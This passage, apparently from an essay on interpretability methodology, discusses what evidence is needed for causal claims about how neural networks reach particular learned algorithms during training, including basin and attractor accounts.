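Saphra accepts that some claims about finished networks, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property, don't require knowledge of the network's training history. Causal claims require interventions, so observing training isn't enough to support them.

The word "causal" can be confusing here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as explaining a model's behaviour by finding the causal mechanisms underlying it. These mechanisms cause the network's answers, so finding them gives a constitutive explanation rather than an etiological one.

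### What a phase or basin account has to show

Stronger causal claims need more evidence. The most modest claim is that changing the recipe changes the share of runs that reach each algorithm. This claim can be causal even if the mechanism is unknown, provided that the experimenters changed only what they say they changed, trained enough seeds at each setting and counted the discarded runs. Qin and colleagues meet much of this standard because their recipes differed only in the copied statements, but their clearest results leave out the unstable runs.

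To claim that the shares arise from basins, researchers also need evidence from longer training, or from disturbing settled networks, that the outcomes are attractors. They would then need to say what moves runs towards each outcome, using quantities they can measure or change during training.

The claim that a particular run reached algorithm A because it started in A's basin needs the most evidence. A researcher has to define the basin as a range of starting weights without referring to the outcome, show that the run started inside it, and check that moving the start across the boundary changes which algorithm the run reaches.
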